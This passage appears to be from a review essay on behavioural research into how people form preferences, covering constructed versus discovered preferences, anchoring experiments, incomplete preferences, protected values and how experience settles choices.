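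Simonson uses "inherent preference" to mean a lasting disposition to like or dislike something, even something that does not exist yet. It differs from a settled preference because the person may have no ranking to report until she encounters the thing. It also differs from what Plott describes, since a person can be disposed to like firm pillows without having a coherent ranking of everything. Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when people experience an object and have few comparisons available. For example, after a shopper has slept on a pillow for a month, how her neck feels should affect her opinion of it more than the labels she read in the shop.

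James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that studying what makes preferences stable is more useful. Their objection has force, because whether someone comes to love or hate a new kind of music, an observer can always say that she was disposed to. The disposition explains her reaction only if a researcher can identify it before she hears the music. Ran Kivetz, Oded Netzer and Rom Schrift proposed a synthesis in which researchers study lasting tastes and the effects of context together, instead of treating them as rival explanations.

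Simonson defended the concept in a rejoinder and later looked for evidence. In 2011 he and Aner Sela compared identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their genes. If identical twins have more similar tastes, genes probably contribute to those tastes. Simonson and Sela reported genetic effects on liking for chocolate, mustard, jazz and hybrid cars. This partly answers the objection that the concept is unclear, because a researcher can collect one twin's tastes beforehand as evidence about the other's disposition. Genes probably affect liking for hybrid cars only indirectly, though, perhaps through a general attitude to novelty or to the environment.

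The twin study also found that people partly inherit a tendency to choose the middle option from a set, which is a standard example of a constructed preference. So the habits people use to construct preferences may be lasting features of a person, which makes it harder to treat "inherent" and "constructed" as opposites.

### When a dollar figure expresses an attitude

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argued instead in 1999 that respondents to surveys on public causes consult an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable feeling of a certain strength, and express it in dollars because the survey requires a dollar amount. Unlike an economic preference, an attitude need not take account of how much of a good the money buys.

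Kahneman and his co-authors discuss a survey in which separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. They suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and answer according to how strongly this image moves them, so the number of birds makes very little difference.

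People have no common rule for converting the strength of a feeling into dollars, so the amounts they give vary widely and are easy to influence. Their rankings of causes should be steadier. The 1979 study of deaths fits this account well, since the two groups' rankings agreed while their dollar figures did not. Gregory and colleagues interpret that result similarly, but still think an analyst can help people build a dollar value. Someone who accepts the attitude account has reason to doubt that the finished figure measures an economic preference, however careful the analyst was.

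The bird survey does not prove the attitude account, since respondents may have ignored the number because they doubted the plan would work. The account also works less well for everyday purchases, where people readily notice the difference between one loaf and ten. But it covers a case that the other theories tend to miss, in which people have firm and lasting feelings about a topic but no ranking of the options in the survey.

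### What would separate the theories

The predictions below are for someone facing an unfamiliar option. They follow from the theories' main claims, though defenders of the theories might qualify some of the predictions.

| Account | The question is repeated | The question is reworded | Experience comes first | The setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Answers hold if the same cues return or she remembers what she said | Answers follow whatever the new wording makes salient | Answers may settle, but where they settle depends on the cues she met on the way | Answers move with new cues, unless she carries an old answer over |
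| Discovery | Answers vary at first, then settle with feedback and incentives | Differences shrink as she gains practice | Answers settle on her own underlying ranking, whatever cues she met | The ranking carries over once she understands the new setting |
| Inherent preference | Answers may vary while she relies on descriptions | Answers move if the wording offers a new comparison | Her reaction to the thing itself outweighs the wording | Her liking returns when she tries the thing again, though choices from descriptions can still shift |
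| Attitude expression | The order of causes holds better than the dollar amounts | Amounts follow suggested figures, and the order changes if the wording evokes a different image | Answers change if experience changes her feelings | Amounts shift, while the order of similar causes mostly holds |

A preference that is stable after experience is consistent with both discovery and construction. A person who has found out what she likes will keep choosing it, but so will a person who made up an answer on her first attempt, remembered it, and was guided by it afterwards.

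A person may also look consistent because she has stopped trying new things. Delaney and colleagues mention that one of them had long assumed celeriac was unpleasant, until somebody persuaded her to try it and she found that she liked it. Before that, her refusals would have looked like a stable dislike. The researchers ran an online game in which 646 Americans spent a budget on bread, worth 65 points, and imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only a rough guess of it until they bought the fruit. Players reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds and tried fewer new fruits as the game went on. Many settled into stable choices with some fruits still untried, and kept losing points as a result. Players also became too pessimistic about the fruits, because they tried the ones they overrated and corrected the mistake, but never tried some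 of the ones they underrated. The game shows that stable choices do not mean people have found their preferences, even if they have preferences to find. Whether they do is a separate question that the game cannot settle, because the experimenters set the values themselves.

In Ferreira and Gravel's models of how a person discovers her preferences over time, she has a definite preference between two options only after trying both. Someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday may still be exploring. If she then picks tea on Wednesday and coffee on Thursday, her choices conflict with discovery unless she likes variety or finds the two equally good. A researcher who ignores the order of the choices will count Tuesday's reversal as an inconsistency too. However, a person who constructed a preference for tea early and stuck to it would also choose consistently, so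 consistent choices can't show that discovery took place.

A better test gives similar groups the same experience but different cues. The groups should end up with the same average valuation if people are discovering preferences they already had, but may settle on different ones if people are constructing their preferences. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, applied this logic to a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. He assigned 200 students at random to 32 small markets, had them taste the mixture, and asked over six rounds how much money they would need to drink more of it. In each round the middle bid set the price, and those who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price.

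The rival to discovery here is the "shaping hypothesis", on which people with vague preferences use the market price to fill them in. In its simplest form, a person's new bid is

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. A student who asked for £2 and then saw a price of £1 would ask for £1.50 next time if θ were 0.5. Under discovery θ should be zero, because other people's dislike of vinegar tells her nothing about her own.

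In the first round, the average bids in the 32 markets differed no more than chance would explain, but by the sixth they differed clearly. The market a student was in accounted for 17% of the variation in bids at the start and 57% at the end. Bids within each market had moved closer together, so anyone watching a single market would have seen students settling on a stable value, and only a comparison between markets showed that this value differed from one market to another.

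This is strong evidence against the simple version of discovery for this good, though a defender could say that six rounds were too few or that the students were imitating one another without changing their minds. A researcher could find out by asking the same students again in private some weeks later, without showing them a price. If the groups still differed, the markets would have helped to form the students' preferences. If not, the prices would have changed the bids without creating a lasting preference, and the researcher would still need to check whether the new answers held when she reworded the question.

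## Missing objectives and missing rankings

The students who priced a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade had little to consider except the taste. Most choices involve more than that, which gives people more ways to lack a settled preference. A woman choosing between two flats may forget that she needs somewhere to keep her bicycle, in which case an objective is missing. Or she may have thought of everything that matters to her and still be unable to say whether she prefers the quieter flat or the one closer to work. In that case a ranking is missing, and reminding her of her objectives won't produce one.

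### What people leave off their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what they want from an important decision. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 possible objectives, such as "geographic location", and asked them to tick the relevant ones. The students matched the ticked items to their own lists. Any ticked item without a match was an objective the student had left out.

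| | Full-time students, choice of MBA programme | Weekend executive students, choice of MBA programme | First-year students, choice of summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 62 of 84 | 70 of 102 | 28 of 33 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but left off her own list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

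In each study, students left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, and many of these were important to them. Among the full-time students, 71% left out at least one of their top five. They ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. The executive students therefore waited about a week before ranking theirs. Even so, 79% had left out at least one of their top five, and 35% had left out the most important one.

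Both of these groups had already chosen a programme. The internship students were still deciding and had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, but they did no better. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

Laziness does not seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the full-time students who wrote the shortest lists should have ticked the most new items, and they didn't. The students were also generous when matching. One treated a wish for diverse coworkers as the same as a chance to meet senior managers, which made that student's list look more complete than it was.

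Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the new company's objectives. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. The executives agreed that the combined list described the company's objectives, but agreeing to a company's goals in a meeting is weaker evidence than ticking an objective as one's own.

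### Did the list remind people or persuade them?

A student who ticks an item may have cared about it all along, or she may have got the idea from the list. Bond and colleagues doubt that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and the students later rated those items as important. They also added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9.

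These replies show that the students were paying attention, but they don't show that the students already had these objectives. The invented objective appeared only at the rating stage, so nobody had the chance to tick it. A student can also sincerely find an objective important the moment she reads it.

The follow-up *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) offers better evidence. The researchers asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. Students who were then asked to check whether they had missed any added only 0.55. Those told that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt added 2.8, and those who were also asked to find at least nine more added 4.9. Across the whole experiment, students rated the additions about as important as their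 original objectives.

These groups had not yet seen a list, so they must have supplied the extra objectives themselves, though some may have invented a few to reach nine. Bond and colleagues accept that people may recall an objective or construct one from more general knowledge. For example, someone who has long worried about her father's health may apply that concern to her internship only when she reads "near family".

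It would be more troubling if different lists led people to adopt conflicting objectives. A researcher could test this by showing one group "a structured programme" and a similar group "freedom to plan my own work". If most people in each group endorsed the objective they saw, the objective would be coming from the list. In both sets of studies, students ticked between about half and two-thirds of the items on the master list. The researchers may have chosen the items well, or people may tend to agree with a list.

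Giving people examples can make their lists of objectives worse. In another experiment by Bond and colleagues, with 158 usable responses, some MBA students saw four sample objectives before writing their own. They later ticked 10.8 items they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help, seemingly because the examples kept their attention on similar things. Category headings such as "personal costs" led students to write more objectives, but they still missed 7.9. Headings looked more useful as a second step. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 when they saw headings, though some of that gain may have come from having another try.

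When Bond and colleagues asked students why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data by sorting the objectives into four categories. Students had produced more objectives than expected in their best category and fewer in their worst. But the researchers identified each student's best and worst categories after counting the objectives, so chance alone would produce such a gap.

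They advise writing a list of objectives alone, trying to double it, and only then looking at anyone else's. This might also help someone who hands a job to an AI agent before thinking of every feature she wants. But the experiments measured only the lists, so they can't show that longer lists lead to better decisions.

### When the answer depends on the weights

Suppose the woman has now remembered her bicycle, and both flats have room for it. Flat A scores 8 out of 10 for quiet and 4 for closeness to work. Flat B scores 5 and 7. If she gives quiet a weight of w and closeness the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

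A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

B: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

Flat A wins if w, the weight on quiet, is above 0.5, and flat B wins if it is below. Ana and Ruth, who voted on the river cleanup, each had one weight for each attribute. In a model of incomplete preferences, a person has a set of weights that all seem acceptable to her, and she prefers one option only if it wins under every weight in the set. Suppose the woman would accept any weight on quiet from 0.3 to 0.7. Flat B wins by 6.4 to 5.2 at 0.3, but flat A wins by 6.8 to 5.6 at 0.7. She has no ranking of the two flats because neither wins under every weight she accepts.

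A small improvement to one flat shows how this differs from indifference. Suppose flat A gets better windows and a bicycle path, raising its scores to 8.2 and 4.2. If she had found the flats equally good, she would now prefer A. But A's total is now 4.2 + 4w, so it wins only if w is above about 0.47. Weights from 0.3 to 0.47 still favour B, and the pair remains unranked. To match B at a weight of 0.3, flat A would have to gain 1.2 points over its original score on each attribute.

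She can make progress without finding an exact weight. If she decides that quiet deserves between 0.45 and 0.55, she still can't rank the original flats, but A would now win if it gained just over 0.3 points on both attributes. A wins outright if she narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.7, and B does if she narrows it to between 0.3 and 0.45. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) develops measures to compare how incomplete different people's preferences are.

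A year in a noisy flat or a conversation with an adviser might narrow her range of weights. The model is consistent with her either discovering the right weights or constructing them.

The same reasoning applies to gambles, with probabilities as the weights. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) used gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. A person who cares only about the average payout should take the first if she thinks the chance of a verb is above about 36%. If she can only say that the chance is between 30% and 40%, she can't rank the two gambles. She may also be unable to rank them if she knows the chance but is unsure how much risk she is willing to take. Economists call these two problems imprecise beliefs and imprecise tastes.

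### Letting people avoid a choice

An experiment that makes everyone choose will hide missing rankings. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that choices reveal a person's preferences directly if those preferences are complete. If they may be incomplete, her choice could express a preference or just be a way to get past the question. Researchers can keep the assumption of completeness by studying only one kind of answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives the example of a psychologist who defined preference by choices and excluded judgements. But then the theory no longer covers the conflicts between choosing and pricing that made people doubt completeness.

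In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small fee to postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. Someone who finds the options equally good has no reason to pay. Some people paid, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". This inference needs a further assumption, because a person might have a preference today and pay in case it changes by next week.

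*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design that charges people for changing their minds. Participants may pick several items from each menu. They later make a final choice from one of the menus, and lose money if they take an item they had not picked. A person who likes two items equally can pick both and later take either without charge, so she has no need to hide her indifference.

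In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. One urn's mixture was known, and its chance of winning fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. The other urn's mixture was unknown but stayed the same. Participants could also let a fair random device choose for them.

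This is the same test as the one with the improved flat. A person with a single estimate of the unknown urn's chance, say 40%, can be indifferent at only one step, because five more percentage points make the known urn better. If she thinks the chance could be anything from 33% to 47%, she may be unable to choose when the known urn's chance is 35%, 40% or 45%. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% used the random device more than once, and most of those did so at neighbouring steps.

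To check for mistakes, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. If people had used the device carelessly, or because they didn't care about small differences, they should have used it here too, but 90% used it at most once. When the researchers instead raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, people used the device at higher known chances of winning, as the model predicts.

The samples are small, and the main analysis leaves out 20 people who made an obviously bad choice, though including them gives similar results. A harder problem is that some people may like to randomise, perhaps because it spreads their risk. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl state the finding more carefully, saying that the pattern contradicts complete preferences only if those preferences also meet a technical condition. They therefore designed another experiment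 to separate incomplete preferences from complete ones that violate the condition.

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they are sure of their preferences. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) had people compare a gamble with a range of sure amounts and say whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Someone who is unsure at every amount from $6 to $9 can't be indifferent at all of them, because $9 is better than $6. The width of the unsure range varied coherently with the gamble, which would be unlikely if people were answering at random, and it showed no systematic change with experience. People with more imprecise preferences also tended to make more variable choices, but imprecision was not the main cause of the violations of standard theory that the researchers examined.

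Nielsen and Rigotti ran the largest of these experiments, with 639 people in the main sample. Participants made 50 comparisons and could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. To give them a reason to be honest, the researchers said an algorithm would learn from their answers and choose a gamble for them in a question they hadn't seen. The algorithm would ignore any question they couldn't answer.

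Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons, so most people could rank most of these gambles. Imprecise beliefs about the probabilities explained little of this. When the researchers told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still gave that answer at least once.

People seemed to understand the difference between "the same" and "I don't know". When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to answer "I don't know" when the gambles were very different and "the same" when they were similar. In another test, with 200 people, the researchers hid some of the payoffs. Almost everyone could still rank two gambles that had the same hidden payoff, but when the hidden payoffs differed, 36% said they didn't know.

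It is harder to separate missing rankings from slips and random variation. Participants also faced the same 50 comparisons without the options of saying "the same" or "I don't know". In 14% of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they chose the other gamble when forced to pick one. Nielsen and Rigotti found at least one such reversal in 95% of participants, and suggest that these people had gaps in their preferences they didn't know about. But occasional slips could produce a similar figure, since a person with complete preferences who slipped one time in 20 would have a more than 90% chance of at least one reversal in 50 comparisons.

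Their better evidence is that the comparisons with the most reversals were also the ones that other people most often said they couldn't rank. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take changed answers to a repeated risky choice as evidence that people's preferences aren't stable and complete. Changed answers are more convincing evidence when people also report being unsure about the same questions.

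### Values without a common scale

All of these experiments involved money, which makes options easier to compare. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that everyday choices often lack such a common scale. They call two values incommensurable if there is no higher value on which a person could compare them. Options are comparable only with respect to some "covering value", such as a job candidate's teaching ability.

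Walasek and Brown describe a university choosing between two candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other scores 40 and 7. The selectors can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown think that if the selectors must consider both, there is no fact about whether 22 points of citation score outweigh 3 points of teaching. The selectors have to base their decision on one of the values.

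This is closer to letting the woman's weights run from 0 to 1 than from 0.3 to 0.7, so that one flat beats another only if it is at least as good on everything. Thinking harder about the weights would not help, because there would be none to find. People can still trade off attributes that serve the same covering value. For example, a candidate's liveliness might make up for some lack of preparation, since both affect teaching.

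Without a common scale, a person can still rank the options on each value and combine the rankings, but the result can be inconsistent. Suppose she ranks three flats A, B, C for quiet, B, C, A for location and C, A, B for price. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so her preferences go in a circle. Walasek and Brown connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which limits how consistently anyone can combine rankings. They think it helps explain preference reversals.

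Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists, but argue that many puzzling choices would be less surprising if there were none. Someone with a wide range of weights could also make many of those choices. The two views differ over large improvements. If the better teacher's citation score rose from 40 to 61, a selector with a range of weights would probably prefer her. On Walasek and Brown's view, the selector would still have no overall comparison between the two candidates. Experiments with gambles can't settle this, and Walasek and Brown deliberately leave them out because gambles may not represent everyday choices.

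### What structured questioning can change

If people's weights are vague but not meaningless, careful questioning might help narrow them. The public value forums that Keeney and colleagues held in West Germany offer some evidence. Participants judged energy policies intuitively and also scored them through a formal model of their values, and the judgments and scores often conflicted substantially. Participants were eager to resolve these conflicts and did so during the forum, tending to move towards more moderate policies in the process.

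Perhaps their extreme first judgements left out things they cared about, and the scoring brought those in. But people in a group may also compromise, or trust a formal model because experts presented it. This matters less if the analyst is openly acting as an architect. The method is expensive and slow, and Keeney and colleagues expected it to suit small groups of opinion leaders and representatives better than large samples of the public.

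Structured questioning faces a different problem when people refuse to make a trade-off. Someone may say that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. Psychologists call this a protected value, and taken literally it gives the forest infinite weight. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on whether people mean such statements.

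The researchers began by asking 50 students about 13 actions, such as dumping factory waste in a river, and the students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked for exceptions, the students could often think of one, but they changed only about 10% of these absolute answers. A later experiment included actions that the researchers did not challenge. In the group that saw both kinds, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for the challenged actions and stayed at about 46% for the others. So the drop came from the challenge and not just from answering twice, though some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Thinking of an exception for one action did not make people reconsider the rest.

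People compromised more often when the harm was unlikely. In one experiment, participants imagined deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some people or wipe out a wild plant. Some said that no amount of a certain kind of harm was acceptable. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat in 43% of such cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in about 8% if it was one in ten. They may have treated one in ten million as zero, so a further experiment also varied the amount of harm. People with protected values responded to that as well, although the amount should not have mattered if any harm was unacceptable.

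Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits people's answers about small risks better than their responses to direct challenges, since most absolute answers didn't change when challenged directly. A person who says "never" may be stating a rule she formed with large and certain harms in mind. She has a settled preference about those cases but may have none about a tiny risk, because she hadn't considered one.

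Baron and Leshner suggest using small harms to measure the trade-offs that people refuse to make directly, then scaling up. Suppose someone would accept a one in a thousand risk of losing a species in return for a benefit worth $1 million. By multiplication, she should accept the certain loss of the species for $1 billion. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would agree to that step.

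## Laboratory experiments on how experience settles preferences

A woman choosing between flats might learn what she wants by living in a noisy one for a year, comparing flats for a week or visiting a few in an afternoon. Experimenters can separate the effects of different kinds of experience by giving similar people different experiences with something new to all of them, then checking how consistent their choices become. If they assign the experiences at random, a difference in consistency between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the experience.

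### Hearing a noise and choosing between noises

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, used noises resembling an emergency broadcast alert because people have no existing preferences among such sounds. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, with louder noises usually earning more. The 84 students knew that most of their pay would depend on their points.

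Each student began with 20 rounds of one of four kinds of experience. One group only read descriptions of the noises. Another read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third group made easy choices, such as six seconds at loudness 6 for either 0.15 or 0.13 points. The last group faced trade-offs, such as choosing between that 0.15-point noise and a louder one of the same length for 0.40 points. Students in both choice groups heard the noise they picked.

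Everyone then chose one noise from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new noises, moving a slider to show how sure they were and hearing each noise they chose. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise over one that she later rated higher. They also timed the choices.

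Students who had heard the noises without making any choices committed violations in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, perhaps because those students had already worked out their trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilised preferences most. But the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they compared, so this part of the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

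The results for confidence were clearer. Students who had made easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had made hard ones. Students who had only heard the noises started out confident and became less so as they faced real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the easy choosers took how easy the early questions were as a sign that they knew their own tastes. If so, asking people how sure they are is a poor way to find out whether a preference is settled.

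Trade-offs would plausibly settle preferences more than exposure does, because a hard choice forces a student to decide how much loudness matters relative to money, and she can use the same weight next time. A student who only hears a loud noise learns how unpleasant it is, but she doesn't have to decide how many points would make up for it.

The second study tested this directly. In it, 182 students read descriptions of five pairs of products, including two microwaves and two bicycles. Half chose between the products in each pair, and half only read about them. All then estimated how important each attribute would be to the average student and marked a range around each estimate. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges. After a third product appeared, the ranges of those who had only read narrowed too. The effect of choosing was small, though, and would not be statistically significant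 on an ordinary two-sided test.

In the third study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwaves, and stated their own weights each time. They became faster, their ranges narrowed, and the share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Choosing at random would conflict with the final ratings about two-thirds of the time, so these preferences were still far from settled. The later choices were also made closer in time to the final ratings, so they would agree with them better even if the students' tastes were only drifting. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the microwaves repeatedly without choosing.

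### An arbitrary first price

People can also become consistent by sticking to an answer they first gave for little reason. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Those with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

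Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. A student might, for example, be willing to pay anything from $10 to $40 for the lesser wine. If her number is 30 and she happens to say she would pay that much, she is committed to valuing the better wine at more than $30. If her number had been 12, the same answer would have committed her only to more than $12. She would value the better wine more in both cases, so her prices would be coherent even though their starting point was arbitrary.

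The products had market prices that students might have been guessing at, so most of the other experiments used unpleasant noises. In one, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. Some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the gap showed no sign of closing as they heard more noises. Both groups sensibly asked for more to hear longer noises. On average, everyone in the experiment together asked for 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty and 66 cents for a minute.

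Consistent prices don't prove that a person had a preference before anyone asked. One student's prices could form a tidy supply curve, but the curve would look equally tidy if she had started from a different number. An economist who saw only those prices couldn't tell whether she already knew what a minute of screaming was worth to her. The same problem arises in Tufano's vinegar markets, where each group settled on its own price.

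The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with longer noises and larger payments, some students first priced a 100-second noise and others a 600-second noise. When both groups then priced a 300-second noise, the first group asked for $5.56 and the second for $3.65, as the construction account predicts. In another experiment, students considered three suggested prices in turn, either rising from 10 to 90 cents or falling from 90 to 10. Their final prices averaged 45 cents in the rising group and 63 cents in the falling group, so the first suggestion had more influence than the last.

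The starting number did not affect how students ranked five minutes of the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They apparently had a view of how unpleasant the noise was, but no fixed rate for turning unpleasantness into dollars. People also lacked a fixed rate for trading one unpleasant experience against another. In another experiment, 59 people traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

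Sometimes people may not even have a preference for or against an experience. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### How well the anchoring result has held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent suggestions and found a gap of about 29%, compared with about 50% in the original. The gap could easily have arisen by chance, and they called the result a failure to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, disagreed because the new data were too noisy to distinguish no effect from a large one. Nearly half the payments people asked for were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low suggestion to reduce them.

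The effect was 0.94 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.26 in the repetition. Simonsohn and colleagues calculated that the new data were compatible with an effect as large as 0.64. That is still smaller than the original, so their argument supports the existence of the effect better than its original size.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka combined earlier results with new experiments in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019). They concluded that suggested numbers generally influence what people will pay, and that differences in procedure don't explain why studies disagree. The form of the answer may matter more. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four anchoring studies with 898 participants, and the effect disappeared in the two where people answered on a visual scale or picked one of two options.

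Independent evidence matters more here because other work by Ariely has had problems. A journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that he wrote with Klaus Wertenbroch, which was his second retraction (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) had shown that 18 of the 20 participants in one group had the same scores on all three tasks as another participant. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened. The retraction does not concern the noise or pricing experiments. For the anchoring result, readers can also rely on other researchers' replications and on Tufano's markets. The claim about hard choices has less independent support.

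### How quickly the effect of a decision fades

Students who named a price for a noise had to name another a minute later, with the first still in mind. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied what happens to preferences after a decision is over. Students imagined that they were about to graduate and rated features of possible jobs from −5 to +5. They then chose between two offers. Bonnie's Best paid more and gave more holiday, while Splendor offered a private office and a shorter commute. The students rated the features again right after choosing, and once more after a delay, by which time they had learned that both companies had moved out of state.

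The table shows how much the average rating favoured the job each student chose. The second experiment added another pair of jobs, which differed in location, training, promotion and whether friends worked there.

| | Before the choice | Just after choosing | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 students, first pair of jobs | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 (one week) |
| 82 students, first pair of jobs | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 (under 15 minutes) |
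| The same 82 students, second pair | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 (10 minutes) |

Students already leaned towards the job they would choose, and deciding strengthened that preference by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. For example, those who chose the higher salary came to mind the cubicle less. Simon and colleagues think this exaggeration helps people decide, and that because it fades, they are free to choose differently later. It might also explain why people buy a coat that seemed perfect in the shop and then don't wear it.

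The fading was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, ratings returned to about their starting level in three of the four groups of choosers, but those of the largest group, the 63% who had picked Bonnie's Best, still strongly favoured it. Simon and colleagues point out that the ratings in the first experiment had faded after a week, but that experiment had only 28 students. Those students had also rated the importance of each feature from 0 to 8. Their importance ratings for the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided. A week later these ratings had recovered only to 4.8, so the students may still have cared less about what they had given up.

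These results are compatible with the lasting effect of an arbitrary price. The students pricing noises kept answering similar questions, so each answer could guide the next, whereas the students choosing jobs had no further use for their inflated ratings. Simon and colleagues expect preferences to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as a driver might if she regrets her choice of car every time she buys petrol. They also expect changes to last longer when the features are new to people. In their own experiments, the jobs were imaginary and a bad choice had no consequences for the students.

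### Why people stop trying things

In the online game with bread and imaginary fruits, many players stopped exploring too early. To find out why, Delaney and colleagues varied how many rounds people played, how much they could spend, how accurate their first guesses were, and how often each fruit was on sale.

Suppose a player can buy three items a round. Bread is worth 65 points, and a new fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. The fruit is worth 60 on average, so trying one costs her 5 points compared with buying bread. If it turns out to be worth 70, she can gain 15 points by buying three whenever it is on sale. If that happens in half of the rounds, the chance of this discovery is worth

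0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 3.75 points per remaining round.

Trying the fruit is worthwhile if she has at least two rounds left afterwards. If the fruit is on sale in only a quarter of the rounds, she needs three. But a player who thinks only about the current round will never try it, because 60 is less than 65.

Many players seem to have reasoned more like that. Among those with 20 rounds, 75% tried nothing new in the last five, although only 58% had by then tried every fruit that was better than bread. Players with 20 rounds also tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than players with only 10, even though the longer game should have given them more reason to explore. Players were less likely to try fruits that were rarely on sale or had a low first guess. By the end of the longer games, they underestimated the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average.

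Players lost little by stopping, since in the twentieth round they earned 95% of what they could have. Changed choices were not always a sign of learning. In 21% of choices, players bought a fruit although they had learned that another one on sale was worth more. A researcher watching them would see both exploration and mistakes. A separate problem outside the game is that people can misjudge how much they will enjoy something they already know.

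### Seeing the possibilities before the options

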